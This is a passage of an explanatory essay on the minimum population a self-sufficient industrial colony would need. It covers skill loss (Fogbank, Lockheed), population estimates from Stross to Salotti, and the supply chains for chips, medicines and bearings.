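The designers had reasons to describe themselves as hard to replace, and MacKenzie acknowledges that some of this testimony came from people resisting a ban on nuclear tests. The Soviet programme is better evidence because it does not depend on their opinion. In 1945, its leaders received a detailed description of an American bomb from a spy and decided to copy it. Nobody from the American project joined them. Copying it took four years, slightly longer than the Americans had taken to develop the original. The programme's scientific leader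 recalled that they had to repeat all the same calculations and experiments. The documents did give them the confidence to pursue fewer approaches at once.

The Soviet Union also had to create an entire industry, so a lack of tacit knowledge was not the only cause of the delay. The Soviet copy worked on its first test. Several other countries also succeeded at their first attempt without much personal contact with earlier programmes, and MacKenzie counts these successes as evidence against the strongest claims about tacit knowledge. People with good scientific training and a great deal of labour can therefore rebuild a difficult technology from explicit knowledge, but a small colony would lack the labour even if it had the training.

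### The case of Fogbank

The United States later had trouble remaking Fogbank, a classified material used in some of its warheads. The National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), which maintains the warheads, needed more of it for a refurbishment programme that began in 2000. Its factories had made Fogbank in the 1980s, but production ended in the 1990s, and workers then dismantled everything except a small pilot plant. According to *Nuclear Weapons* (2009), a report by the congressional watchdog GAO, the agency had kept few records of the process, and almost everyone who knew how to run it had retired or left.

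The NNSA recognized the danger and made a sensible plan. It would finish a new factory early enough to leave two years for relearning the process, practise in the pilot plant in the meantime, and look for a substitute that was easier to make. It carried out none of these steps properly:

- **The factory** started about a year late, partly because of a dispute over safety rules, which halved the time for relearning.
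- **The pilot plant** lost its funding after 2003. Work resumed in 2004 and showed that certain techniques greatly affected the quality of the material, but the agency did less of it than planned.
- **The substitute** was set aside because managers were confident that people who had made Fogbank before could do so again. The navy also preferred the material it knew.

In March 2007, the agency discovered problems with the final batches. It made Fogbank a priority for its laboratories and factories, but still delivered the first refurbished warhead a year late, in September 2008. GAO put the extra cost at $69 million. Of this, $22 million went to solving the production problems, $23 million to developing a substitute after all, and $24 million to keeping an assembly plant on standby, which included maintaining its technicians' skills while they had no warheads to assemble.

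The NNSA denied that it had forgotten how to make the material. In a statement reprinted in the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *NNSA FAQ on FOGBANK* (2009), it blamed the usual difficulties of starting a complex process from scratch, though it conceded that retirements had made the task harder, and said the new Fogbank was at least as good as the old. In another post, the Center argued that poor planning and management may have mattered as much as a lack of trained people. That seems fair, because opening the factory a year late would have caused trouble even with an experienced staff.

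Even so, the missing knowledge was the kind that is easy to leave out of a record. Nukewatch's *Curating the Stockpile* refers readers to an article from the Los Alamos laboratory on how production resumed, and sums up its technical lesson as "It's the impurity, stupid!" A recipe lists what people intend to put into a material, so it is much less likely to mention an impurity that nobody meant to include.

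The agency recovered the process within about eight years of starting the programme. It had a pilot plant, three design laboratories, several factories and tens of millions of dollars. A colony that had closed its only plant for an essential material could not count on having any of these, and might not have eight years' supply of the material stored.

### Forgetting while the factory stays open

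A firm can lose skill without stopping production. Lockheed built 250 L-1011 TriStar airliners between 1970 and 1984 and recorded the hours of labour for each one. Its workers improved quickly, and the 112th plane took about a sixth as much labour as the first. The hours per plane then rose again and reached a second peak in 1980, three years after a strike and while output was increasing.

Benkard, in *Learning and Forgetting*, explained this rise by treating the firm's experience as something that wears out. If E is experience and q is the number of planes built in a month, then:

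E this month = 0.96 × E last month + q last month

By Benkard's estimates, an aircraft manufacturer retains only about 61% of its experience after a year. He also estimated that doubling experience cuts the labour needed to build a plane by 35 to 40%. On these figures, a year without production would raise the labour needed for the next plane by about 40%.

Individual workers may have forgotten little. Lockheed laid people off when orders fell and often could not get the same people back. Its union contract also let workers move into vacant jobs by seniority, so one vacancy could put as many as ten people into jobs they had to learn. Even a shorter version of the same plane set the firm back, because only about 70% of the tasks carried over.

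In Benkard's equation, if a factory builds q machines every month, its experience eventually levels off at 25q. A factory with a tenth of the output would therefore need between four and five and a half times as much labour for each machine. The exact numbers mean little, because they extend results for one airliner to machines in general. But if experience does fade, a colony that builds one pump a year will never become very good at building pumps.

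Experience may not always fade so fast. In *How Much Did the Liberty Shipbuilders Forget?*, Thompson (2007) used archival records to check earlier findings of rapid forgetting in American shipyards during the Second World War. He found that the loss was much smaller than others had estimated and may have been zero. Lockheed's output varied between 4 and 42 planes a year, which may explain the contrast with Lockheed. Benkard notes that military production is usually steadier, which makes forgetting much harder to detect.

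Lockheed also never lost the ability to build an airliner. It became slower, which a colony could tolerate if it had labour to spare.

### Ways to keep skills alive

Training a successor before the expert leaves is the most obvious protection, and it takes far less work than reconstructing the skill afterwards. In Collins's study, four of the twelve links through which laboratories learned to build the laser involved someone moving for a long period. For a trade that takes ten years to learn, a colony would have to choose the apprentice about ten years before the master retired.

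Apprentices also need real work. When the United States stopped full nuclear tests, its weapons laboratories continued with smaller experiments and computer simulations. According to the Institute for Advanced Study's *How Do You Know a Nuclear Weapon Works*, this helped them recruit and train a new generation, although senior managers still said that confidence in the weapons ultimately rested on expert judgment. A colony could likewise make a small batch of every essential drug each year, even when its stores are full. Specialists are at particular risk of losing a skill that goes unused. When conditions kept changing in simulations by Ben-Oren and colleagues, people were ten times as likely to lose a tool while it was not useful as while it was. The specialized population went from having more tools than the undivided one to having fewer.

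Records need regular work too. The Federation of American Scientists' *Classified Nuclear Weapon Drawings Missing at Labs* reports that US Energy Department inspectors found that nuclear weapons sites could not always locate drawings of the weapons as built. Los Alamos's system also let people change drawings without an approved notice. If wealthy institutions with strict security can lose track of such important documents, a colony can't assume that its archive will still match its machines after fifty years of repairs. One way to check, which works only while an expert is alive, would be to have a trainee follow the instructions while the expert watches, staying silent unless the trainee needs help. Each time the expert has to step in, the manual is missing something.

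Simpler designs reduce how much people must preserve. A pump with ten parts takes less time to learn than one with a hundred, so the same number of people can train more backups for each skill. In a model by Winters and Charbonneau (2025), *Modelling the emergence of open-ended technological evolution*, technology that serves a society's needs poorly requires more upkeep when it is more complex, so removing parts can leave the society better off.

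Simplifying takes time, however, because people have to find out which parts they can do without. The laboratory that used banister rail could test its laser within minutes, but testing a simpler water pump or heart drug might take years. The navy's doubts about a substitute for Fogbank were reasonable in 2000, when scientists could not yet use computer models to show that it would work as well. A colony's founders would do better to test the simpler designs before they left, while they could still use the originals if those designs failed.

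## How many people would a self-sufficient industrial base need?

Besides keeping its skills, a colony would need enough people to do the work. Published estimates of how many range from 22 to more than a billion. The larger figures come from writers who asked how far existing industrial economies could shrink, while the smaller ones come from researchers who started from the daily tasks of an imagined Mars settlement.

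### Shrinking the world economy

Stross based his upper limit of a billion on the people already supporting the industrial system in 2010. In the passage that Marginal Revolution quotes, he counted roughly everyone in the North American free-trade area and the European Union, plus Japan, Taiwan and the industrial zones of China. He left out rural China because he thought its farmers contributed nothing to the industrial system. His lower limit of 100 million is a rougher estimate. He suggested that civil aviation alone might take half a million people, but gave no numbers for the other sectors he named, such as mining, oil refining and universities.

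His most useful calculation is about training. A group that needs only 500 experts in a speciality has to train about 20 new ones a year, which implies an average career of 25 years. If the training takes five years, another 100 people are studying at any time, and some of the 500 must teach instead of doing the work. More than 20 students must start each year, because some drop out or find they chose the wrong career.

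In the extract in Equitable Growth, Stross refers to thousands of skilled occupations of this kind. Even 10,000 occupations with 600 people each would account for only 6 million people. The rest of his 100 million would have to feed, house, teach and care for the specialists, or do less specialized work in industry. He did not estimate how many people that would take.

Stross later gave a higher figure, telling Nick Beckstead that industrial civilization probably needs at least a billion people. Beckstead, a research fellow at the Future of Humanity Institute, was asking sceptics about space colonization. This time Stross included entertainment and support for people who don't work, along with manufacturing, science and education. In the same conversation, he said it was extremely hard to see how a colony could replace that civilization with fewer than hundreds of thousands of people. He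 seems to have meant this as a lower bound, since he gave no reason to think that hundreds of thousands would be enough. Beckstead's notes contain no calculation for either figure.

The economist Tyler Cowen, replying to Stross in Marginal Revolution, guessed that a billion people, mostly from wealthy countries, would be about 15% poorer. He did not give a minimum population. His guess assumes that poor countries would still exist, but with much smaller economies. Losing most of their output would hurt, because even very poor countries often supply valuable raw materials. If the world shrank but kept its present mix of rich and poor, he thought it would take far more people to maintain current living standards.

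John Quiggin had better evidence, because he used a large group of countries that came close to supplying itself. In the second half of the twentieth century, the mostly rich members of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) did most of the world's manufacturing and innovation. They bought some raw materials from poorer countries, which a fairly small part of the world's workforce produced, and made nearly everything else themselves. Their combined population did not reach a billion until 1980, so Quiggin treats a billion as an upper bound on the number of people needed to run a modern economy.

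The bound is loose. OECD countries had many competing makers of cars, steel and chemicals, and a group that cared only about survival could manage with one maker of each. But those countries made the goods of 1980, when a factory could run without the microchips that now control most machinery.

Quiggin's second calculation uses the United States today. He takes its population as 400 million, which is generous, and notes that trade equals about 20% of its output. He reasons that if 400 million people produce four-fifths of what they use, another 100 million abroad could produce the rest. He adds another 100 million to meet whatever needs those foreign workers can't meet from American goods, for a total of 600 million. This estimates the labour in the imports, but it doesn't show that 600 million people chosen in this way would include makers of every essential import.

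Neither calculation implies that a smaller population would fail. Quiggin was answering people who worry about falling birth rates, so he only needed to show that a billion people would be enough. He mentions Stross's figure of 100 million as a possible minimum and says it would matter mainly to people who want to colonize space. One of his readers thought even 100 million was too high, and guessed that 500,000 to a million people could support an advanced civilization with the right automation and smaller factories.

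### What countries of different sizes can make

The physicist Casey Handmer tried to estimate the minimum population by comparing countries. In *How to Industrialize Mars*, a 2018 talk, he asked which of the 27 most populous countries could domestically produce nearly all the technology behind the most advanced machines, such as container ships, fighter jets, rockets, computers and nuclear weapons. He concluded that a complete industrial base needs hundreds of millions of people.

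The countries he gives as examples have somewhat fewer people. He says Germany, with 82 million people, and South Korea, with 51 million, have essentially complete industries. But he also describes Germany as a hub for the rest of Europe and points out that South Korea lies between Japan and China. Countries with such neighbours can buy the parts and tools they lack, so an isolated country would need more people than they have.

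Smaller countries do much worse. Cuba has 11 million people, a mild climate and ample natural resources, and economic isolation gave it a strong reason to make its own goods, but it has not become self-sufficient. Handmer puts Australia's population at 22 million and says the country is "not even close" to self-sufficiency. He thinks Iceland's 350,000 people would fall to eighteenth-century living standards within a few years if imports stopped.

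This method treats what countries choose to make as if it were all they can make. Australians import cars because it is cheaper, and nobody knows how many of their imports they could make themselves if they had to. Cuba is a fairer test because it had less choice, but it has also been poor, so we can't tell how much its small population, rather than its poverty, limited what it made. The evidence shows that no country of Cuba's size makes everything a modern economy uses, but we can infer much less from it about whether one could make a shorter list of essentials.

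### The city of a million

A million is the figure people quote most often for an independent settlement on Mars, largely because Elon Musk, the founder of the rocket company SpaceX, made it his target. Smithsonian magazine's *A Million People on Mars May Not Be Wishful Thinking* describes a study by Kevin Cannon and Daniel Britt that found a city of that size could become self-sufficient in consumables such as food within a century. Their scenario begins with about a dozen people, and ships carrying 100 to 200 more arrive at every launch opportunity, roughly every 26 months. Cannon and Britt took the million from Musk's plan and did not calculate how many people it would take to replace the city's factories.

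Marshall Brain's *Imagining Elon Musk's Million-Person Mars Colony* also assumes a population of a million and works out what it would require. At 25 people an acre, for example, housing would cover about 62 square miles. Calculations like this can show whether a city of a million would fit somewhere, but not whether a self-sufficient industrial base needs a million people.

Handmer did try to justify the figure of a million people. He argued that a thousand people with superb practical skills could probably make anything, but not everything as fast as it wore out. To keep up, a million Martians would have to do the work of 100 million people on Earth. Handmer thinks this may be possible after 50 to 100 years of transport and building, if machines raise each person's output about a hundredfold. That would be a larger gain than industrialization has brought so far, since by his own figures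 output per person in industrial societies is 30 to 60 times that of pre-industrial ones.

He admits that this is a hope. In his book of the same year, *How To Industrialize Mars*, he puts the requirement at "in excess of a million people" and imagines a settlement that starts with 100 and doubles at every launch opportunity. At that rate it would pass a million in about 29 years, although Handmer says 40. For a decade or more of that time, the city would be too big to evacuate but too small to survive alone. In the talk, he says the hardest part of the transition would come between about 1,000 and 100,000 residents, when they would have to build up the mines and basic materials industries before they could make much else.

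Other writers on Mars settlement also think small settlements would stay dependent on Earth. Handmer reports that Robert Zubrin, president of the Mars Society and a well-known advocate of settlement, expects industrial independence to take millions of people and many centuries. James Ball, reviewing Kelly and Zach Weinersmith's book *A City on Mars* for The Spectator, summarizes their view that even 10,000 settlers would rely heavily on Earth. These are informed judgments given without supporting calculations.

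### Salotti's 110 settlers

The most detailed calculation gives a far smaller number. Salotti (2020), in *Minimum Number of Settlers for Survival on Another Planet*, asked how many people could survive on Mars if all help from Earth stopped. His method has four steps:

1. **Time available.** Work out how many hours the average resident can work in a Martian year, which lasts 16,487 hours. Salotti subtracts time for sleep, meals and washing, then removes a quarter of the total to allow for children and old people.
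2. **Time required by one person.** List every activity needed for survival, and estimate how long each would take someone who lived completely alone. There are 31 activities, from mining to child care.
3. **Sharing.** Divide each of these times by a sharing factor, which grows with the number of residents, n. For example, he estimates that 100 people who share an oxygen plant each need to put in only one twenty-fifth of the time that a lone settler would.
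4. **Comparison.** Add up the reduced times and find the smallest n for which the total is less than the time available.

If r is the time one person alone would need for an activity, each of n residents needs:

r / n^α

The exponent α measures how much work sharing saves. At α = 0, each resident adds as much work as the last. At α = 1, the total work is the same for a thousand people as for one. Oxygen production has an exponent of 0.7. Farming has an exponent of only 0.3, since twice as many people eat twice as much food.

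The figures below apply his tables to a settlement of 110 people. The last column gives the total hours as full-time jobs of 1,800 hours per Earth year.

| Activity | Hours per Martian year for one person alone | Sharing exponent (α) | Hours for each of 110 residents | Full-time jobs in the settlement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Air management | 380 | 0.7 | 14 | 0.5 |
| Farming | 940 | 0.3 | 229 | 7 |
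| Making solar cells | 1,880 | 0.6 | 112 | 4 |
| Making clothes, including space suits | 1,880 | 0.6 | 112 | 4 |
| Chemical industry | 5,640 | 0.6 | 336 | 11 |
| Metal production | 5,640 | 0.6 | 336 | 11 |

Salotti reports that the time available first exceeds the time required at 110 people, but his published steps don't quite lead to that number. He says that sleep, meals and washing take about 10 hours in every 24, or 41.7% of the time, which leaves 58.3% for everything else. But he calculates the time available by multiplying 41.7%, rather than 58.3%, by three-quarters. The result is 31.25%, or about 5,150 hours per resident. With 110 residents, the time required in his tables adds up to about 6,780 hours per resident, and it doesn't fall below 5,150 until there are about 250 residents.

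Using 58.3% instead gives each resident about 7,210 hours and lowers the minimum to about 93. He also allows one-twelfth of people's time for sport, culture and entertainment in his text but only 940 hours in his table, which is a smaller discrepancy. Replacing the 940 hours with one-twelfth brings the minimum back to 110, so the headline figure is about what his assumptions imply, despite his arithmetic error.

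### What the 110 would be living with

Salotti assumes that the settlers already have a base when they have to start surviving alone. He assumes they have few other supplies from Earth, partly because vehicles, computers and robots last only about ten years. After that, they must rely on what they can build. They live under a shared dome at about a third of Earth's air pressure, grow food in glass greenhouses with iron frames, and filter their water through natural materials. They make their own solar cells and space suits without computers or robots. He concedes this would be difficult, but assumes they could do it.

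He also suggests that the settlers might accept incomplete protection from radiation in exchange for sunlight and windows, though this could shorten their lives by three to five years. A modern society would take centuries to develop, as groups of volunteers founded new bases and added industries. The 110 would therefore have something like the industry of 1900, plus solar cells and pressurized buildings. Stross was asking about a different society, so the two estimates conflict less directly than they appear to.

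Salotti and Stross disagree about how much work particular products take. Salotti allows the equivalent of four full-time jobs for all clothing, including space suits, whereas Stross thought designing and building one kind of suit took hundreds or thousands of people. A simpler suit based on an existing design would take much less effort, but the settlers would also have to make its fabric, seals and valves. Salotti allows only about 58 full-time jobs for all the settlement's mining, metalworking, chemistry, glassmaking and textile work.

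These small numbers follow from how long Salotti assumes each activity would take a person living alone. Such a person could supposedly run an entire chemical industry for their own use in 3,000 hours per Earth year, a demanding but possible workload. All 31 activities together would take the equivalent of about 17 full-time workers. Salotti based the list of activities on his team's entry in a Mars Society design contest and set the uncertainty ranges by judgment. He cites no measurements of how long it takes to make, for instance, a solar cell from sand.

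The minimum population depends heavily on these times. If the industrial activities took ten times as long, it would rise from 110 to about 1,400. If they took a hundred times as long, it would be about 45,000, though that figure is only a rough indication because Salotti meant his formula for a limited range of populations. The minimum also rises if sharing brings a smaller benefit. Lowering the exponent for industry from 0.6 to 0.45, which is within the range Salotti considers plausible, raises it to about 225.

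The method also treats hours as interchangeable. In a real settlement, a farmer's spare hour does not help the chemical plant unless the farmer also knows some chemistry. Salotti mentions loss of know-how as one way a small society could collapse, but his minimum does not allow for it. With 11 full-time jobs covering plastics, medicines and every other chemical product, many essential processes would depend on one or two people.

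Salotti's approach is more convincing as a way to compare plans than as a prediction that 110 people would survive for good. *Parametric equation for the settlement of mars* (Salotti, 2019) had already applied it to a settlement that still received supplies, converting each year's shortfall in working time into tonnes of cargo from Earth. Cargo needs are easier to check against experience than a prediction of permanent survival.

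### A crew of 22

The smallest figure comes from *An Exploration of Mars Colonization with Agent-Based Modeling* (Arguello, Hammer and colleagues, 2023), which studied how stress and personality would affect the crew of a mining colony, rather than industrial self-sufficiency. It used an agent-based model, which simulates individuals and derives the group's outcome from what happens to them. Each colonist had one of four personality types and some mix of management and engineering skill. Colonists worked in pairs on essential tasks, and accidents and missed shipments damaged their health and their ability to cope.

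The team called a colony stable if its population stayed at ten or more for 28 years, or recovered to ten within about a year and a half of falling below it. They chose ten because the crew had five tasks that each took two skills: providing air, water and food, removing waste, and handling emergencies. The smallest initial crew that met this standard was 22.

They ran the model only five times. Crews of 30 and 34 also succeeded, but crews of 26 and 38 failed. Adding four people to a successful crew should not make it fail, so chance probably had a large effect on these results. The outcome also depended on dividing the crew equally among the personality types. Colonists labeled "neurotic" died at a much higher rate than the others, and the population tended to stabilize once few of them remained. Arguello and colleagues suggest that an all-"agreeable" crew might do better, which could lower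 the minimum further.

The simulated crew had a finished habitat and a nuclear generator, which the team assumed would work for at least seven years, a quarter of the simulated period. The colony began with about three years' supplies. A ship was due every 78 weeks with food for the next 78, and could also bring up to four new colonists. The model's rules include local production of food, air and water, but the team wrote in their results that they had not assumed any.

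So the 22 simulated colonists were never isolated, and none of them had to replace a generator, a pump or a space suit. George Mason University's *CDS researchers conclude that Mars colony could survive* nevertheless presented the figure as the minimum needed "to build and maintain" a colony. It would be more accurate to say that a well-supplied outpost might need to start with about two dozen people to always have at least ten left.

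### The estimates side by side

| Estimate | Question it answers | Technology | What comes from outside |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 million to 1 billion (Stross, in Marginal Revolution) | How many people could maintain today's technology? | Current | Nothing |
| At least 1 billion, or at least hundreds of thousands for a colony (Stross, to Beckstead) | How many people does industrial civilization need, and what is the least a replacement could have? | Current | Nothing |
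| 1 billion (Cowen, in Marginal Revolution) | How much poorer would a smaller world be? | Current | Some goods and raw materials from poor countries |
| Under 1 billion (John Quiggin) | How many people have already been enough? | That of rich countries up to 1980 | Some raw materials |
| About 600 million (John Quiggin) | How many people do the work behind American consumption? | Current | Nothing, once foreign workers are counted |
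| Hundreds of millions (Handmer) | How large are the countries that can make nearly everything? | Current | Whatever those countries import |
| More than 1 million (Handmer) | How small could an independent city on Mars be? | Far more automated than today's | Decades of cargo, then nothing |
| 110 (Salotti) | How many people could do the work of bare survival on Mars? | Basic industry and solar cells, without computers or robots | A finished base and a few supplies |
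| 22 (Arguello and colleagues) | How large a crew can withstand stress and accidents? | A modern habitat | The habitat, power, regular food and some newcomers |

Only Salotti calculated a minimum for a group that has to do its own industrial work, and the times he used were informed guesses. Quiggin's upper bound is the most reliable of these figures because it is based on real populations, but it is little help in planning a small colony. Handmer's comparison of countries also uses real data, but it cannot show what a country would make if it had to. The estimates by Stross and Cowen, and Handmer's figure of a million people, are guesses, though all three gave some of their reasons.

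*Mars Colonization*, a review of the obstacles to settlement, also cites a figure of at least 5,000 people for long-term survival, but it does so when discussing whether settlers could have enough children. Like the genetic estimates for starships, the figure doesn't account for industrial labour.

### Why the numbers are so far apart

A simple formula, which none of these writers used, illustrates how reasonable people can reach such different answers. It divides a society's work into two kinds. Some work, such as farming, cooking, nursing and teaching, grows with the population. The rest is fixed, and an industrial base needs it however few people it serves. A chip plant needs most of its engineers whether it supplies a town or a continent, and a medical school has to teach surgery even to three students.

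Let N be the number of residents, w the workers that each resident supplies on average, and v the workers that each resident's own needs absorb. If half the residents work, w is 0.5. Let F be the fixed work, in worker-years per year. The society can do all its work only if:

wN ≥ vN + F

Subtracting vN from both sides and dividing by w − v gives the minimum population:

N = F / (w − v)

If w is 0.5 and v is 0.4, four out of every five workers look after the residents' own needs, which leaves one worker per ten residents for the fixed work. The society then needs a million residents if the fixed work takes 100,000 people, and 100 million if it takes 10 million.

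| Workers absorbed by each resident's needs (v), with w = 0.5 | Population needed if F = 100,000 | Population needed if F = 10 million |
|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 500,000 | 50 million |
| 0.40 | 1 million | 100 million |
| 0.45 | 2 million | 200 million |
| 0.49 | 10 million | 1 billion |
| 0.50 | No population is enough | No population is enough |

With F at 10 million, raising v from 0.40 to 0.49 increases the required population from 100 million to a billion, which is Stross's whole range. Nobody knows v for a colony that accurately. It would probably be higher on Mars than on Earth, because settlers have to make their air and maintain pressurized buildings as well as replace their equipment. Turyshev puts equipment replacement, including growth, at about 1.8 tonnes per resident a year. If v reaches w, bringing in more people does not help, because each newcomer uses as much labour as he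 or she supplies. The society could then survive only by working longer hours, accepting a lower standard of living or finding another source of labour, such as machines.

F depends on how many specialities the society needs and how few people can sustain each one. If it needs 10,000 specialities, each with Stross's 500 experts and 100 trainees, F is 6 million. At w = 0.5 and v = 0.4, the population would then have to be 60 million, not far below his lower limit. With only five people in each speciality, F would be 50,000 and the population 500,000. A colony could also need fewer people if it did without some specialities. Leaving out civil aviation, which employs half a million people by Stross's estimate, would reduce the required population by 5 million.

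Five people might be enough to preserve a speciality, but not to staff an oil refinery. Stross chose five hundred people per speciality as a convenient example, and many narrow trades could probably manage with fewer if they had fewer customers. The gap between these two figures accounts for most of the difference between a colony the size of a city and one the size of a large country.

By the same arithmetic, 110 residents could spare only 11 people for fixed work, enough to staff two posts around the clock at about 4.9 people each. Salotti's settlers do better because they work very long hours, which raises w, and because he assumes that most industries can shrink a long way before they stop working. Some probably can. A blacksmith can make a few tools for a village, and a small furnace still makes iron, though it uses more labour per tonne. The formula exaggerates the difficulty by treating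 part of the work as fixed, whereas Salotti's exponents allow every industry to shrink smoothly down to a single person. Choosing between them would require listing the goods a colony could not do without and finding the smallest team that has made each one.

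## Which goods are hardest for a small economy to make, and what happens when trade stops?

The first goods a colony could make are mostly heavy and simple. Handmer expects settlers on Mars to start with oxygen, water and methane, then move on to plastics, masonry and steel. Special alloys, motors and batteries come later, followed by medicines and household appliances, and finally computers. Turyshev proposes a similar order, in which settlers start by piling loose soil over buildings as a radiation shield and import valves, seals, sensors and precision bearings until they have proved they can make each of them.

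This order saves the most freight, but it barely reduces dependence on Earth until the end. Handmer's rockets each need 2,000 tonnes of oxygen to fly home, so making oxygen locally saves a huge weight of cargo, while computers weigh almost nothing compared with the passengers. He suggests a robot arm could be 95% plastic by weight, but it would still need imported motors and controllers.

Simple products also depend on many others. Brain gives the example of aluminium foil, which has only one part. Making it takes a rolling mill, a smelter and a mine, and building those takes steel, cement, trucks and engines. Some of the dependence is circular, since making computer-controlled machine tools requires other computer-controlled machine tools.

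Turyshev includes a test of whether an industry with such circular needs can keep itself going. In the simplest case there is one product, and making each unit uses up an amount a of the same product, in worn tools and parts. To have d units left over, the factories must make x units, where:

x = d / (1 − a)

Suppose an industry uses a fraction a of the machines it makes. If a is 0.2, it must make 125 machines to have 100 to spare. If a is 0.9, it must make 1,000, and if a is 1, it has none to spare, so a must be below 1. With many products, a becomes a table showing how much of each product is needed to make the others, and a similar condition applies to the whole table. Extra steel can't make up for a missing bearing. Turyshev warns that meeting the condition on paper does not show that the settlement knows how to carry out the processes in the table.

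### From a chip back to a mirror

Semiconductor chips have one of the longest supply chains of any product. TSMC, a Taiwanese company that makes chips to other firms' designs, puts the cost of its first three plants in Arizona at $65 billion. It expects them to create 6,000 direct jobs, plus tens of thousands in construction and at suppliers. The first plant alone employs about 3,000 people, according to Taiwan News. That is three times the population of the settlement in Turyshev's main example. TSMC as a whole has more than 83,000 employees, most of them in Taiwan, and SemiAnalysis' *TSMC Overseas Fabs* describes a dense cluster of chip firms around the Taiwanese city of Hsinchu.

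TSMC buys the machines that print circuits onto silicon. Those that print the finest patterns use extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light and come from the Dutch company ASML. The newest model costs more than $350 million, according to TrendForce. ASML's *2025 Annual Report* lists more than 44,000 employees, 5,100 suppliers and €4.7 billion spent on research and development in one year.

The machine produces the light by firing laser pulses at tiny droplets of tin in a near vacuum. ASML says its latest sources do this 60,000 times a second, turning each droplet into plasma 40 times hotter than the surface of the sun. The German firm TRUMPF (2025) makes the laser, the newest version of which has more than 450,000 parts and weighs over 20 tons.

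Almost every material absorbs EUV light, so the machine has to focus it with mirrors instead of lenses. Another German company, Zeiss, makes these mirrors from more than 100 layers. According to Tom's Hardware's *Zeiss expands German site that caps ASML's EUV scanner output*, the newest optics have more than 40,000 parts, and Zeiss spends months machining each mirror. To check the mirrors, it needs a vacuum chamber with over 100,000 parts. Even in one of the world's richest industries, the supply of these optics limits how many EUV machines ASML can build. The chain also includes pure silicon, gases, chemicals and dozens of other machines.

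These staff numbers overstate what a colony would need, because the companies serve the whole world. ASML sold 535 machines in 2025, or one for every 82 employees. But 82 trained people could not build one machine a year on their own, since most of the knowledge is necessary whether a company builds one machine or 500. Brain roughly guesses that a Martian electronics industry would need 50,000 specialists, though he says a proper estimate would take months of analysis. His figure also covers smartphones, data centres and keeping up with progress on Earth, which a colony could leave out if it only wanted to keep its pumps running.

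A colony could also settle for much older chips. The first commercial microprocessor, which Intel sold in 1971, had about 2,300 transistors, while a modern chip can have billions. A slightly more capable chip than Intel's could control an air plant, though it could not run today's AI systems. Manufacturers printed the chips of the 1970s with ordinary lamps and lenses, so the colony would not need the tin droplets or the hundred-layer mirrors. It would still need extremely pure silicon, clean rooms, dozens of chemicals and people to repair the equipment. For the colony's founders, the size of the smallest team that could do all this is more useful to know than the number of people TSMC employs.

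### Medicines and bearings

Medicines are hard for a small economy to make because it needs many kinds in small amounts. In 2023, the International Space Station stocked 106 medicines for a few healthy, carefully selected adults. Turyshev reports that 54 of the 91 medicines with a recorded shelf life had one of three years or less. If a settlement made all 106 itself and each lasted three years, it would have to make a batch about every ten days, and each medicine would have its own ingredients, equipment settings and purity tests. A town ten times as large could manage with the same number of batches.

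A settlement with children, pregnant women and old people would need a longer list of drugs than the space station does. It would also need drugs for rare conditions. Turyshev calculates that an illness striking one person in 1,000 each year is almost certain to appear at least once a decade in a settlement of 1,000. Handmer thinks Martians could make most drugs once they had general chemicals and electronics. That seems plausible for a city of a million, but in a town of 1,000 the chemists would spend most of their time switching from one drug to the next.

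Precision bearings are hard for a small economy to make because of the circularity Brain describes. A bearing lets a shaft turn with little friction, and nearly every pump, fan, motor and vehicle has several. The steel balls inside a good one are round to within a thousandth of a millimetre. Manufacturers grind them on machines whose own shafts turn on precision bearings, and check them with even more accurate instruments. Even the robots that pile up soil in Turyshev's plan rely on imported drives, seals and bearings.

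Unlike the newest chips, many bearings have a simple substitute: the oiled plain metal sleeve, which steam engines used for generations. These sleeves waste more power and need more attention, but a village workshop can make them. They are less suitable for some of the fast or very accurate machines in chemical plants and machine shops, including the grinders that make better bearings.

### What a thousand residents wear out

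Turyshev's figure of about 1.8 tonnes of new equipment per resident each year, from his October 2026 study, starts with a stock of 30 tonnes for each of 1,000 residents. He divides this into six classes with different lifetimes:

| Equipment | Tonnes per resident | Assumed life (years) | Tonnes to replace per resident each year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Farming equipment | 3 | 20 | 0.15 |
| Pressurized buildings and frames | 4 | 50 | 0.08 |
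| Power supply | 3 | 20 | 0.15 |
| Cooling and heat disposal | 2 | 25 | 0.08 |
| Life support, chemistry and medicine | 3 | 10 | 0.30 |
| Industry, vehicles, tools and instruments | 15 | 20 | 0.75 |
| Total | 30 | | 1.51 |

Population growth of 1% a year accounts for the other 0.30 tonnes. Factories and tools make up half of the replacement, so a large share of the settlement's industry goes toward replacing its own equipment. Turyshev chose these lifetimes as design assumptions, and the total ranges from 1.2 to 3.3 tonnes across the lifetimes he considers reasonable.

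If the settlement imported all this equipment, it would need an average of 11.8 megawatts (MW) of electricity, more than half of it for crop lighting. Making the equipment locally would raise demand to 19.5 MW. Turyshev assumes that processing a kilogram of material takes 30 kilowatt-hours and that 80% of the output passes inspection, so each usable kilogram takes 37.5 kilowatt-hours. Making 1,810 tonnes a year would therefore take an average of 7.75 MW. If half the equipment came from Earth, total demand would be 15.7 MW. The total with all equipment made locally could range from 13.5 to 58.8 MW, depending on how long equipment lasts and how much energy the processes take. Factories on Earth supply this energy for imported goods, so it doesn't appear in the settlement's own electricity demand.

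Wear also limits how large an industry can grow. In one of Turyshev's examples, a settlement begins with 3,000 tonnes of equipment and needs 30,000. It can reach that in about 13 years by adding 3,000 tonnes a year, but if it adds only 1,000, the stock levels off at about 19,900 tonnes because equipment then wears out as fast as it is added.

A separate example in the study follows a single factory that makes 100 tonnes a year of some product the residents can live without for a while. Buying the same goods from Earth for ten years would take 1,000 tonnes of deliveries. With the factory, the total falls to 419 tonnes:

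| Delivered from Earth over ten years | Tonnes |
|---|---|
| The factory, with its power and cooling | 123 |
| Finished goods while production builds up over three years | 150 |
| Ingredients and other process materials | 85 |
| Other support, including replacement power equipment | 61 |

The factory saves its own weight in freight after about three years, so it is worth having. But at full output it still needs 16.1 tonnes of imports a year. A settlement could report that it made 100% of the product itself, yet production would stop soon after imports ended. Turyshev chose the input values, like the equipment lifetimes, to illustrate the point. If production took eight years to build up instead of three, the deliveries would rise to 644 tonnes.

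Turyshev thinks that pilot plants and limited local production are credible goals for the next 10 to 20 years, given steady funding, and that broad industrial renewal would take several decades more. He gives no date for full independence, partly because nobody knows whether people can stay healthy and raise children in low gravity. His industrial figures would not support a date either, because they measure equipment in tonnes and group thousands of products under "industry, vehicles, tools and instruments". A settlement would have to pass his test for total output to sustain itself, but it could pass and still lack a product it needs, such as a catalyst.

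### Cuba and North Korea

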